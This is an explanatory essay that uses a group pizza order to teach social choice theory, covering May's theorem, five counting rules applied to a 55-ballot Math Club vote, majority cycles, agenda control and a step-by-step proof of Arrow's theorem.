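# Choosing one pizza for everyone: how groups combine different preferences, and what this suggests for AI and human values

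## What makes ordering a pizza together a problem of social choice

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' different preferences into a single decision. Elections are its best-known subject, but three friends who can afford only one pizza have the same problem. Alice wants mushroom, Bob wants pepperoni and Charlie wants pineapple, but all three will eat whichever pizza they order.

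The 18th-century French scholars Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began the field of social choice by proposing rival voting methods. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), earlier writers studied the properties of particular methods, while Arrow started from the properties a method ought to have and asked which methods have them. Teachers often illustrate the subject with small groups making ordinary plans. Magazinnik's MIT lecture *Social Choice* uses three friends who must pick between an art museum, a pond and a baseball game, and the AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* has a purchasing agent that must pick one holiday destination for Alice, Bob and Cory.

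### Rankings, profiles and rules

An alternative is anything the group could choose, so here each pizza is one alternative. A ranking is one person's ordering of the alternatives from best to worst. Suppose the friends' rankings look like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | mushroom | pepperoni | pineapple |
| Bob | pepperoni | pineapple | mushroom |
| Charlie | pineapple | mushroom | pepperoni |

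The whole table is a profile, the complete list of everyone's rankings in one decision. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any profile into a group choice or a group ranking. It must cover every profile because, in Arrow's setting, the group looks for a procedure before it knows what its members want. "Order mushroom when the table looks like this" is not yet a rule, because it gives no result if Bob stops liking pepperoni. Two procedures are the same rule if they always produce the same result, even if one uses a show of hands and the other a count of paper slips.

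One modest requirement for a rule is that if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the group must too. This is called the unanimity condition, or Pareto condition. It doesn't constrain how the group ranks the pizzas in the table, because the friends disagree about every pair. If we added an anchovy pizza that all three ranked below mushroom, the group could not rank anchovy above mushroom. That would rule out an obviously bad ranking, but it wouldn't settle the friends' disagreement about the original pizzas.

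Moulin's *Voting and Social Choice* separates two tasks that a rule might perform, electing a single outcome and ranking all the outcomes for the group from best to worst. The friends only need a winner. With a group ranking, they would also know what to order if the pizzeria ran out of mushrooms, but a ranking is much more demanding because it has to place every pizza in a consistent order.

Rankings don't show how strongly a person wants each alternative. A utility is a number that measures this, and many different utilities fit the same ranking. If Alice gives mushroom 10, pepperoni 9 and pineapple 0, she hardly minds losing to Bob. If her numbers are 10, 1 and 0, she minds a lot, but her row in the table is the same. Arrow left utilities out on purpose because he saw no meaning in adding one person's utilities to another's. Moulin adds the practical worry that if intensity counts, a few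 fanatics can outweigh a majority with milder preferences, and people who fake strong preferences do better than honest ones. Other theorists, most prominently the economist Amartya Sen, concluded that rankings alone don't provide enough information.

### Tastes, facts and private choices

Friends choosing a pizza together have to combine different preferences. If they voted on whether the pizzeria on the corner was still open, they would be pooling evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Condorcet worked out when pooling evidence helps. If each of three friends, judging independently, has a two-in-three chance of being right, the majority is right with probability 20/27, about 74 percent, and this probability approaches certainty as more such people join. It doesn't rise if everybody has read the same out-of-date opening hours, and if each person is more often wrong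 than right, the majority does worse than any one of them. The choice between mushroom and pepperoni has no such fact to settle it. List's *Democracy, deliberation, and voting* distinguishes an "epistemic" defence of majority rule, that it finds the truth, from a "procedural" one, that it has the properties people want from a way of deciding. Only the procedural defence applies to the friends' disagreement over toppings.

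What people want depends on what they believe, so tastes and facts can be hard to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning. Their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. So even the unanimity condition is safest when people know what they are choosing, as they mostly do with pizza.

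If each friend pays for their own drink, Alice can have water and Bob can have beer, so there are no preferences to combine. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, gives the example of neckties, where each man in a market can get the colour he wants without first finding out what the majority prefers. He contrasts this with national defence, since two citizens of one country can't each have a different amount of it. Friedman was arguing for leaving more to markets, but the distinction holds whatever one thinks of that argument. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock say the essential difference is that a collective choice requires two or more people to agree on a single alternative. The pizza is a collective choice because the friends can afford only one. With money for three small pizzas, each friend could choose their own.

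### Two pizzas: the easy case

Suppose the pizzeria has no pineapple tonight. Of the two remaining pizzas, Alice and Charlie prefer mushroom and Bob prefers pepperoni, so they order mushroom by two votes to one. Most people would use majority rule here without a second thought, but it is one of many possible rules. Three friends who each favour one of two pizzas can produce eight profiles of preferences. A rule must assign mushroom, pepperoni or a tie to each profile, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules.

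The mathematician Kenneth May gave a reason for picking it out. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, set four conditions on a rule for two alternatives:

- It gives exactly one answer (one alternative, the other, or a tie) for every possible profile.
- It treats people alike. If Alice and Bob swap ballots, the result stays the same. This is anonymity.
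- It treats the alternatives alike. If everybody switches to the opposite pizza, the result switches too. This is neutrality.
- It responds to support. If a pizza is winning or tied and someone moves towards it, that pizza wins outright. This is positive responsiveness.

May proved that majority rule meets all four conditions and that no other rule does. An example with three people shows how the proof works. Suppose Alice wants mushroom, Bob wants pepperoni and Charlie is indifferent, which May allowed. If Alice and Bob both change sides, neutrality requires the result to flip. But each pizza still has one vote, and under anonymity only the numbers matter, so the result must also stay the same. It must therefore be a tie. Now suppose Alice and Bob keep their original votes, but Charlie decides he would rather have mushroom. Mushroom was tied and has gained a supporter, so by positive responsiveness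 it wins, two to one. It still wins if Bob switches to mushroom too. The same steps with the pizzas exchanged show that pepperoni wins when it has more votes. In a larger group, the argument starts with equal votes for each pizza and adds supporters one at a time.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives another argument, which applies to groups with an odd number of members who each have a definite favourite. Suppose a rule picks pepperoni when Bob wants pepperoni but Alice and Charlie want mushroom. If the rule treats all people alike and all pizzas alike, it must side with the minority in every two-to-one split. If Charlie then switches to pepperoni, Alice becomes the minority and the order changes to mushroom. Pepperoni has lost because it gained a supporter, which is absurd.

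The word "independent" in the title of May's paper means that any one condition can fail while the other three hold. Hansen (2009), in slides with the same title, gives a rule for each failure, illustrated here with friends choosing a pizza. Counting Alice's vote twice violates anonymity. Requiring mushroom to have more than twice as many supporters as pepperoni violates neutrality. Declaring a draw unless everyone agrees violates responsiveness, because if two friends want mushroom and Bob moves from opposing it to being indifferent, the result is still a draw. Finally, a rule that returns both pizzas when the vote is tied fails to give one answer.

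Each of these rules can be reasonable. Alice may be paying for most of the pizza. A criminal court deliberately favours acquittal, and a group that has already ordered pepperoni has some reason to require more than a bare majority to cancel it. Magazinnik concludes that anyone who finds majority rule wrong for some decision probably objects to one of May's conditions. In one of the lecture's examples, a whole street votes on what one resident should have for breakfast. The objection there is presumably to anonymity, because the resident who has to eat the breakfast gets no more say than anyone else.

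### What the example holds fixed

Some people doubt that even two options are so simple. MacIver (2016), in *Three thought experiments on majority voting*, describes nine friends who meet regularly for dinner. Five love pizza, four love barbecue, they vote, and they have pizza every time. Each vote meets May's conditions perfectly. In a variant the group splits four and four, and a ninth friend whose tastes keep changing decides every dinner alone. MacIver also imagines 51 percent of a population voting for a bill that kills the other 49 percent. These cases leave May's proof standing. They bring out how much the conditions leave aside, and why one evening's pizza is such a comfortable example. It takes at least these things for granted:

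- The options are known. Nobody argues about what is on the menu, and nobody gains by controlling it.
- Everyone affected is at the table. There is no flatmate who will come home to the leftovers without having had a vote.
- Little is at stake, and roughly the same for each person. Friedman thought a bare plurality good enough where the matter is small and the minority has no strong feelings, and nowhere near enough for free speech. Majority rule leaves the fewest people disappointed, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice makes clear, that amounts to the greatest total satisfaction only when all of them have equally much to lose.
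- Anyone can leave. Charlie can go home and cook. Buchanan and Tullock stress how much harder it is to withdraw from a state, where the losers usually have to live with the result.
- The decision happens once, so nobody builds up a string of defeats like the four barbecue lovers.
- The rankings are honest. Moulin notes that one can read a voting rule as the tool of a benevolent planner who already knows what people want, or as a procedure that runs on whatever people choose to report. In the second reading they may have reason to lie.

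Relax any of these and majority rule needs a further defence, even with two pizzas.

### When pineapple comes back

Now the pizzeria finds some pineapple, so Charlie's favourite is back on the menu. Counting first choices gives each pizza one vote. Mushroom had beaten pepperoni two to one, but the two are tied once pineapple is included, although nobody has changed which of them they prefer. Moulin retells an old story about an airline passenger who is offered fish or chicken and asks for fish. When the flight attendant adds that there is also pasta, the passenger switches to chicken. A person who does this seems confused, but a new option can change a group's choice between two old ones even when every member is perfectly consistent.

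May had hoped to derive a group's larger choices from its preference between each pair of alternatives. But suppose a majority of the friends prefers mushroom to pepperoni, a majority prefers pepperoni to pineapple, and a majority prefers pineapple to mushroom. They know the group's preference on every pair but still can't tell what to order, because each topping loses to another. Arrow's reply to May, which Hansen quotes, was that pairs settle the matter only if the group's preferences fit together into an ordering, and nothing guarantees that they will. Arrow's own theorem, published in 1951, shows that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting.

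With these rankings, any rule that treats all the friends alike and all the pizzas alike has to declare a three-way tie. If we rename the pizzas so that mushroom becomes pepperoni, pepperoni becomes pineapple and pineapple becomes mushroom, Alice's ranking turns into Bob's, Bob's into Charlie's and Charlie's into Alice's. The table still has the same three rows, only in a different order, so the rule can't favour any pizza over the others. If there were only two pizzas and each of the three friends had a favourite, such a rule would never be forced to declare a tie.

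Other profiles with three pizzas do allow a winner, but May's conditions no longer single out one way of finding it. Arrow pointed out that many methods satisfy these conditions once there are more than two alternatives, including counting first choices and adding up places in the rankings. Going from two pizzas to three also raises the number of possible profiles for three people from 8 to 216, and the number of rules, by Grossi's formula, from 6,561 to 7²¹⁶, which has 183 digits.

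*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) narrows the possible rules further by adding conditions, two of which are the most important. First, if a fourth friend turns up whose favourite is the pizza already winning, that pizza must not lose as a result. Second, a losing pizza must not act as a spoiler. If mushroom would win without pineapple on the menu, and would beat pineapple in a straight vote, then adding pineapple must not make mushroom lose unless pineapple itself wins. Under these and some more technical conditions, the group must choose among the winners under Minimax, a rule that looks for the pizza whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. This result applies only to people who accept the added conditions. Holliday and Pacuit acknowledge that other conditions lead to other rules, and they leave open which set is better. The choice of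 rule can matter a great deal, since a made-up set of 55 ballots can yield five different pizzas under five defensible counting rules.

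## Five counting rules that pick five different pizzas from the same ballots

In February 2014 the undergraduate Math Club at the University of Michigan heard the results of a vote on pizza toppings. Sarah Koch, an assistant professor who helped organise the club, had asked the students to rank cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, pineapple and ham from 1 to 5. According to the university's *The Math of Voting*, the postdoctoral researcher Angélica Benito counted the 55 ballots in five ways. Cheese won on first choices, with 32.7 percent. Mushroom won a runoff between the top two toppings. Pepperoni won when Benito eliminated toppings one at a time, ham won when she compared them in pairs, and pineapple won when she gave points for every place on the ballot.

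The pizza vote was, in the article's word, a "ruse". Koch wanted the department to switch from Styrofoam cups to ceramic mugs, and the pizza tallies were a warm-up for a vote on the mug design. When Benito asked which rule they should use for the mugs, the club went with the loudest shouts, which were for "Borda!", the points rule that had picked pineapple. An undergraduate, Jinesh Shah, won the design vote, and the department sold 125 of the mugs.

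### The ballots

The article reports the winners but prints no ballots. The following profile is a reconstruction that fits all of its figures:

| Ballots | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | cheese | pineapple | ham | pepperoni | mushroom |
| 12 | mushroom | ham | pineapple | pepperoni | cheese |
| 10 | pepperoni | mushroom | ham | pineapple | cheese |
| 9 | pineapple | pepperoni | ham | mushroom | cheese |
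| 4 | ham | mushroom | pineapple | pepperoni | cheese |
| 2 | ham | pepperoni | pineapple | mushroom | cheese |

Other sets of ballots would also produce five different winners, but this one comes from an earlier problem. Malkevitch's 1999 student handout, *Who Should Win This Election*, posed a problem with 55 voters and five choices. The American Mathematical Society's web column *Voting and Elections* has a 55-voter election in which the same five rules produce five different winners. The University of Kentucky's *Worksheet 1* (2002) credits its problem to the society's website and prints the rankings, with college mascots as the alternatives. The table above replaces the Boilermakers with cheese, the Bruins with mushroom, the Tigers with pepperoni, the Wildcats with pineapple and the Irish with ham.

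The numbers seem more likely to have come from a classroom example than from 55 students whose votes happened to match it, though the arithmetic is the same either way. In the abstract for the talk, *How (un)fair are elections?*, Benito promised "authentic voting UM data" but didn't mention pizza, so the source isn't certain.

### Counting first places

Under plurality rule, the pizza with the most first-place votes wins. Cheese has 18, mushroom 12, pepperoni 10, pineapple 9 and ham 6, so the club orders cheese, even though the other 37 ballots all rank it last.

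Plurality is easier to defend than this result suggests. It is simple to use, since each person names one pizza and someone counts hands, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* warns against underestimating that advantage. Cheese also gives 18 people their first choice, while no other topping does that for more than 12. If people loved their favourite and found all the other pizzas equally dull, cheese would be the right pizza to order. But plurality treats a second choice the same as a last choice, so the count doesn't show whether the people who didn't vote for cheese would mind eating it.

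Borda made this complaint in the 18th century. In the encyclopedia's version of the example, 21 people vote on three candidates. The candidate with the most first places, 8, loses a two-way vote against either of the others by 13 to 8. An alternative that loses every two-way vote is called a Condorcet loser. Cheese is one here because it loses to each of the other toppings by 37 to 18.

### Adding runoffs

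In a top-two runoff, an alternative with a majority of first places wins outright. Otherwise, the two with the most first places go to a majority vote. With ranked ballots nobody has to vote again, because the rankings already show which finalist each person prefers. The finalists here are cheese and mushroom. All 37 people whose favourite wasn't cheese prefer mushroom to cheese, so mushroom wins 37 to 18.

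This rule is attractive because the winner must win a straight vote between two alternatives, the one case where May's theorem singles out majority rule. A Condorcet loser can never win that final. But first places alone decide who reaches it, so extra support can hurt an alternative. Suppose nine of the 18 cheese fans move mushroom from the bottom of their ballots to the top. Mushroom now has 21 first places, pepperoni 10 and cheese only 9, so mushroom's opponent in the final is pepperoni instead of cheese. Pepperoni wins by 30 to 25, and mushroom has lost because nine people came to like it better. The encyclopedia entry gives a smaller example of the same failure, with 17 voters, and calls it surprising.

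A sequential runoff, also known as instant runoff or ranked-choice voting, eliminates only one pizza at a time. If no pizza has a majority of first places, the rule eliminates the one with the fewest and transfers each of its ballots to the highest-ranked pizza remaining on that ballot. This repeats until one pizza has a majority, which here means at least 28 ballots.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pineapple | Ham |
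|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Round 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | out |
| Round 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | out | out |
| Round 4 | 18 | out | 37 | out | out |

Ham drops out first, and four of its six ballots go to mushroom and two to pepperoni. Pineapple drops out next, and all nine of its ballots go to pepperoni, which overtakes both leaders. When mushroom drops out, its 16 ballots also go to pepperoni, because those voters prefer pepperoni to cheese.

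People who vote for an unpopular topping therefore still have a say in the later rounds. *Making Voting Equitable* (Malkevitch, 2022) presents the method as a response to the worry that an ordinary runoff eliminates a popular choice too early. Pepperoni had the third-most first-place votes, so it would not have reached a top-two runoff. According to OpenTextBookStore, Australia elects its House of Representatives this way, and the International Olympic Committee uses a version of it to choose host nations.

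The worry remains, though, because ham is eliminated first even though nobody ranks it below third. Something similar happened in Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives, a case study in Haensch's *The Story Your Ballot Doesn’t Tell* (2026). Nick Begich had broad support but too few first choices, and the Democrat Mary Peltola won the sequential runoff. In both kinds of runoff, an alternative needs enough first places to survive the early counting before being acceptable to other people can help it.

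### Comparing the toppings in pairs

Condorcet's method compares every pair of alternatives by majority vote and elects the one that beats all the others, called the Condorcet winner. It gives no special weight to first places. In the next table, each number shows how many people prefer the topping in that row to the topping in that column.

| | Ham | Pineapple | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese | Row total |
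|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | – | 28 | 36 | 33 | 37 | 134 |
| Pineapple | 27 | – | 43 | 29 | 37 | 136 |
| Pepperoni | 19 | 12 | – | 39 | 37 | 107 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 26 | 16 | – | 37 | 101 |
| Cheese | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | – | 72 |

Ham wins all four of its contests, though it beats pineapple by a single vote. Pineapple beats the other three, pepperoni beats mushroom and cheese, and mushroom beats only cheese. This order, from ham down to cheese, is the reverse of the order by first-place votes.

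The case for ham is that whichever other pizza the club orders, a majority would have preferred ham. Foley and Maskin make this their first argument for Condorcet voting in *Condorcet Voting*, part of the Democracy Reform Primer Series. They argue that the will of the majority should prevail, and that only a rule that elects the Condorcet winner always respects it. They add that the method favours compromise. In Alaska, Begich was the Condorcet winner because he would have beaten each rival in a two-way vote.

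Ham also does well under other rules that the American Mathematical Society's column describes. One rule gives a topping a point for each ballot that ranks it in the middle or higher. Ham gets all 55 points and pineapple gets 45. Another, by the psychologist Clyde Coombs, repeatedly eliminates the topping with the most last places until one has a majority of first places. Cheese, mushroom and pepperoni are eliminated in turn, and ham then beats pineapple 28 to 27.

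### Adding up the places

The Borda count gives each topping one point for every topping ranked below it on a ballot. With five toppings, first place earns four points, second three, third two, fourth one and last none.

| | 1st (4) | 2nd (3) | 3rd (2) | 4th (1) | 5th (0) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 9 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 136 |
| Ham | 6 | 12 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Pepperoni | 10 | 11 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 107 |
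| Mushroom | 12 | 14 | 0 | 11 | 18 | 101 |
| Cheese | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 72 |

Pineapple wins by two points. The count rewards broad acceptability, measured by average place. Pineapple's 136 points from 55 ballots mean that voters ranked it above about 2.5 other toppings on average. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) argues for the rule on the grounds that it uses more of what people have written down. Plurality ignores everything below first place, and two-way votes ignore where each pair sits in the whole ranking.

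A topping's Borda points are also its row total in the table of pairs, because it earns one point each time a person prefers it to another topping. Condorcet's method counts how many contests a topping wins, and Borda's adds up the votes it gets in all its contests.

The Borda count can therefore never elect a Condorcet loser. The 55 ballots give 550 points in total, an average of 110 for each topping. A topping that loses all four contests gets at most 27 votes in each, so at most 108 points, and some other topping must have more. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) credits Fishburn and Gehrlein with proving in 1976 that every other rule that gives points for places elects a Condorcet loser for some set of ballots. The paper's own calculations, for 101 voters, suggest that the risk falls as a rule's points get closer to Borda's.

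### Ham or pineapple

Cheese is hard to defend on these ballots except on grounds of simplicity. Ham and pineapple both have serious defenders among philosophers and voting theorists. The encyclopedia entry lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams as favoring the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett as favoring the Borda winner.

Condorcet's and Borda's rules disagree about ham and pineapple. Twenty-eight people prefer ham and 27 prefer pineapple, so ham beats pineapple under Condorcet's rule. But the 27 put pineapple ahead by a total of 36 places, while the 28 put ham ahead by a total of only 34, so pineapple scores higher under Borda's. Much of pineapple's advantage comes from the nine people who rank pineapple first, pepperoni second and ham third. Each of them counts as one vote for pineapple over ham under Condorcet's rule but gives pineapple a two-point lead under Borda's,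 because pepperoni lies in between.

A supporter of Borda can treat that gap as evidence of a stronger preference. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, gives this idea a formal basis. Arrow required the group's ordering of two alternatives to depend only on how people order those two, which rules out using the strength of their preferences. Maskin relaxes this requirement just enough to let strength count, and proves that the Borda count is then the only rule that also meets several other standard conditions. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by adding a condition that small changes in people's preferences shouldn't affect the outcome too much.

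But the gap is weak evidence, because strong and mild preferences can produce the same ranking. Its size also depends on what the pizzeria sells. If pepperoni were off the menu, ham would win the Borda count as well. Foley and Maskin hold that people's views of a third candidate shouldn't decide a contest between two serious ones. They see merit in the Borda count but prefer Condorcet's method for elections, partly because voters can more easily exploit Borda's by misreporting their preferences.

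Saari's argument for Borda doesn't rely on intensity. It starts from an example that Condorcet published in 1785 against points rules, shown here with pizzas in place of candidates:

| Ballots | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | mushroom | pepperoni | pineapple |
| 1 | mushroom | pineapple | pepperoni |
| 29 | pepperoni | mushroom | pineapple |
| 10 | pepperoni | pineapple | mushroom |
| 10 | pineapple | mushroom | pepperoni |
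| 1 | pineapple | pepperoni | mushroom |

Mushroom is the Condorcet winner, beating pepperoni 41 to 40 and pineapple 60 to 21. Pepperoni wins the Borda count with 109 points to mushroom's 101. Condorcet noticed that changing the points would make mushroom win only if a second place were worth more than a first. This is because both toppings come last on 11 ballots, but pepperoni has 39 first places and 31 seconds, while mushroom has 31 firsts and 39 seconds.

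Saari replies that some of the ballots cancel out. The 81 people include ten who share Alice's ranking, ten who share Bob's and ten who share Charlie's. Each pizza comes first, second and third equally often on these thirty ballots, so Saari concludes that they give no reason to favour any pizza. Three more ballots, one for each of the reversed rankings, cancel in the same way. The remaining 48 people all put pineapple last and prefer pepperoni to mushroom by 28 to 20. Mushroom's majority came entirely from the ballots that Saari sets aside. The encyclopedia's author finds this the most persuasive argument against always electing the Condorcet winner, and cites a proof by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki that no rule that always elects that winner can let such groups cancel.

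But twenty of those thirty people do prefer mushroom to pepperoni. Someone who cares about the choice between these two will see no reason to ignore a two-to-one majority just because the same people also have views about pineapple. Saari's argument is most convincing to people who already think the whole ranking matters, which is the point in dispute.

Borda has another advantage, though it doesn't settle that question. Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more alternatives, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner will sometimes give people a better result if they stay at home. This can't happen with the Borda count, because an honest ballot adds more points to a pizza the voter likes more than to one they like less.

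In the Math Club profile, pineapple would have won under both rules if just one of the 12 people who rank mushroom first, ham second and pineapple third had swapped ham and pineapple. The mathematician Edward Nanson found a way to use Borda's points and still elect the Condorcet winner. In the encyclopedia's version, his method removes every alternative with a below-average Borda score, recounts and repeats. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, so it survives each round. Here pepperoni, mushroom and cheese all fall below the average of 110, and ham beats pineapple in the recount. The economist Duncan Black proposed electing the Condorcet winner when there is one and using the Borda count when there isn't. For Alice, Bob and Charlie, Black's rule still gives a three-way tie, with three Borda points for each pizza.

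## Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

For Alice, Bob and Charlie, Black's rule ends in a tie because each pizza loses a vote to one of the others. Condorcet described this pattern, a majority cycle, in 1785. The economist Steven Landsburg uses it to explain Arrow's theorem in a 2010 blog post, The Big Questions' *Straight Arrow*, with slightly different toppings. In Landsburg's version the three friends share a pizza every day and their tastes keep changing. The pizzeria makes them name a second and third choice in case it runs out of something. One Tuesday their rankings are:

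| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | anchovies | mushrooms | pepperoni |
| Bob | mushrooms | pepperoni | anchovies |
| Charlie | pepperoni | anchovies | mushrooms |

Alice and Charlie prefer anchovies to mushrooms, Alice and Bob prefer mushrooms to pepperoni, and Bob and Charlie prefer pepperoni to anchovies. Each pizza wins one vote by two to one and loses another by the same margin. As Su points out in *Social Choice and the Condorcet Paradox*, whatever they order, two of the three would prefer the pizza that beats it. Each friend's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different pair of friends makes up each majority.

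Larger groups can have cycles too. The American Mathematical Society's column has a set of 39 ballots on which A beats B by 25 to 14, B beats C by 27 to 12, and C beats A by 26 to 13. It also gives a method for constructing more cycles by starting with any ranking and repeatedly moving the bottom alternative to the top to get the next ranking. With five people and five toppings, this method produces a cycle in which every topping loses to another by four to one, so the majorities in a cycle needn't be narrow.

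### Choosing the order of the votes

Suppose the friends hold two votes on Tuesday. Two pizzas face each other, and the winner faces the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | They order |
|---|---|---|---|
| anchovies or mushrooms | anchovies | anchovies or pepperoni | pepperoni |
| mushrooms or pepperoni | mushrooms | mushrooms or anchovies | anchovies |
| pepperoni or anchovies | pepperoni | pepperoni or mushrooms | mushrooms |

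The pizza left out of the first vote always wins. Charlie can get pepperoni by suggesting that they vote between anchovies and mushrooms first, provided the others vote for the pizza they like better each time. This is called agenda control. It wouldn't work on the Math Club's 55 ballots, because ham beats every other topping head-to-head and would win in any order.

A longer agenda can even lead the group to choose a pizza that everyone likes less than another one on the menu. An example adapted from University of Pennsylvania voting notes adds a pizza with tinned mushrooms, which each friend ranks just below the one with fresh mushrooms. In three majority votes, anchovies beat fresh mushrooms, pepperoni beats anchovies, and tinned mushrooms beat pepperoni with the votes of Alice and Bob. The friends order tinned mushrooms, although all three would rather have fresh.

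### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. In the form that has become standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain. The rule gives a result for every possible profile, including those in which people are indifferent between some alternatives. Three friends can rank three pizzas in 13³ = 2,197 ways if they may have ties.
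- Group ranking. The result is always a ranking of all the alternatives. It may contain ties, but it must be transitive: if the group ranks anchovies at least as high as mushrooms, and mushrooms at least as high as pepperoni, it ranks anchovies at least as high as pepperoni.
- Unanimity. If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If every person orders two alternatives the same way in one profile as in another, the group must order those two the same way in both.
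- No dictator. A dictator is a person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives and a finite group of at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions.

It's easy to meet any four of these conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails only the condition that the method always give a ranking, because it sometimes produces a cycle. The Borda count fails only independence. Copying Alice's ranking fails only the last condition. Using a fixed list with anchovies always at the top fails only unanimity.

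Arrow's theorem also requires at least three alternatives. In *Arrow's Theorem, Take Two* (The Big Questions), Landsburg corrects an attempt to illustrate the theorem with two people on a desert island who disagree about jazz and rap. They could adopt the rule of playing whatever both want, and jazz if they disagree. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, including independence, because there is no third alternative that could affect the choice between jazz and rap.

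### When the pepperoni runs out

The Math Club's ballots illustrate independence, the hardest of the conditions to picture. Pineapple won the Borda count with 136 points to ham's 134. If the pizzeria has no pepperoni, the club can strike it from every ballot and count again, with three points for first place among the four remaining options. Ham loses the 36 points it earned by ranking above pepperoni, and pineapple loses 43, so ham now wins 98 to 93.

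Nobody has changed their mind about ham and pineapple, but pepperoni was ranked between them on 11 ballots, nine of which favoured pineapple. Removing pepperoni takes a point off pineapple's lead on each of those nine ballots and a point off ham's lead on each of the other two, so pineapple goes from winning by two points to losing by five.

Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same menu, whereas here the menu gets shorter. Arrow blurred this distinction with his example of a candidate who dies after the polls close, and scholars have argued about it ever since. Maskin connects the two cases by treating a withdrawn alternative as one that everybody ranks last. If all 55 people move pepperoni to the bottom of their ballots, ham beats pineapple by 153 to 148 under the original points. The group's order of ham and pineapple has changed although no individual's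 has, which independence forbids.

### Why somebody must be a dictator

We can show that if the friends' rule meets the first four conditions, one of the friends must be a dictator. Landsburg's proof starts from Tuesday's profile and assumes that some pizza comes out on top. It also assumes that if the group ranks one pizza above another, it keeps doing so as long as none of the higher-ranked pizza's supporters change their minds. Neither assumption is among Arrow's conditions. *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (Starr and Moon, 2010) follows a proof by Amartya Sen that doesn't need the second assumption, and a short argument removes the need for the first.

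Could the group rank anchovies and pepperoni equal on Tuesday? Alice alone prefers anchovies, so by independence the tie would have to recur on every day when Alice prefers anchovies to pepperoni and the other two prefer pepperoni. Here are two such days:

- On Wednesday, Alice ranks anchovies, mushrooms, pepperoni, and the other two rank mushrooms, pepperoni, anchovies. Everyone prefers mushrooms to pepperoni, so the group does too. Since pepperoni ties with anchovies, mushrooms must also rank above anchovies.
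- On Thursday, Alice ranks anchovies, pepperoni, mushrooms, and the other two rank pepperoni, mushrooms, anchovies. Everyone prefers pepperoni to mushrooms, so the group does too. Since anchovies tie with pepperoni, anchovies must also rank above mushrooms.

On both days, Alice prefers anchovies to mushrooms and the other two prefer mushrooms. By independence, the group must order that pair the same way both times, but it has reversed the order, so the tie is impossible. The same argument, with the names changed, rules out the other ties on Tuesday, because every pair of pizzas splits the friends two to one.

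One pizza therefore comes top on its own. Suppose it is anchovies. Then the group has ranked anchovies above pepperoni even though Bob and Charlie both prefer pepperoni. If mushrooms had come top, the group would have ranked them above anchovies, though only Bob does. If pepperoni had, the group would have ranked it above mushrooms, though only Charlie does. In each case one person's preference has prevailed over the other two's, and the rest of the proof works the same way whoever that person is.

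By independence, Alice gets her way whenever she prefers anchovies to pepperoni and both Bob and Charlie prefer pepperoni to anchovies. Landsburg calls this a "smidgen" of dictatorial power, and it grows. Suppose Alice ranks anchovies first, pepperoni second and mushrooms third, while Bob and Charlie both rank pepperoni first and the other two pizzas in any order. The group ranks anchovies above pepperoni because the friends are split on that pair as before. It ranks pepperoni above mushrooms because everyone does. Since the group's ranking is transitive, the group also ranks anchovies above mushrooms.

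Bob's and Charlie's views about anchovies and mushrooms made no difference to this result. By independence, nobody's view of pepperoni can make a difference either. So the group ranks anchovies above mushrooms on every day when Alice does, whatever the others want. Similar steps cover all six possible preferences between two pizzas:

| | Alice's ranking | Bob and Charlie | The group's ranking | Alice now always gets |
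|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anchovies, pepperoni, mushrooms | pepperoni first | anchovies over pepperoni (Alice's first win), pepperoni over mushrooms (unanimous) | anchovies over mushrooms |
| 2 | mushrooms, anchovies, pepperoni | anchovies last | mushrooms over anchovies (unanimous), anchovies over pepperoni (Alice's first win) | mushrooms over pepperoni |
| 3 | anchovies, mushrooms, pepperoni | anything | anchovies over mushrooms (step 1), mushrooms over pepperoni (step 2) | anchovies over pepperoni |
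| 4 | pepperoni, anchovies, mushrooms | anchovies last | pepperoni over anchovies (unanimous), anchovies over mushrooms (step 1) | pepperoni over mushrooms |
| 5 | mushrooms, pepperoni, anchovies | pepperoni first | mushrooms over pepperoni (step 2), pepperoni over anchovies (unanimous) | mushrooms over anchovies |
| 6 | pepperoni, mushrooms, anchovies | anything | pepperoni over mushrooms (step 4), mushrooms over anchovies (step 5) | pepperoni over anchovies |

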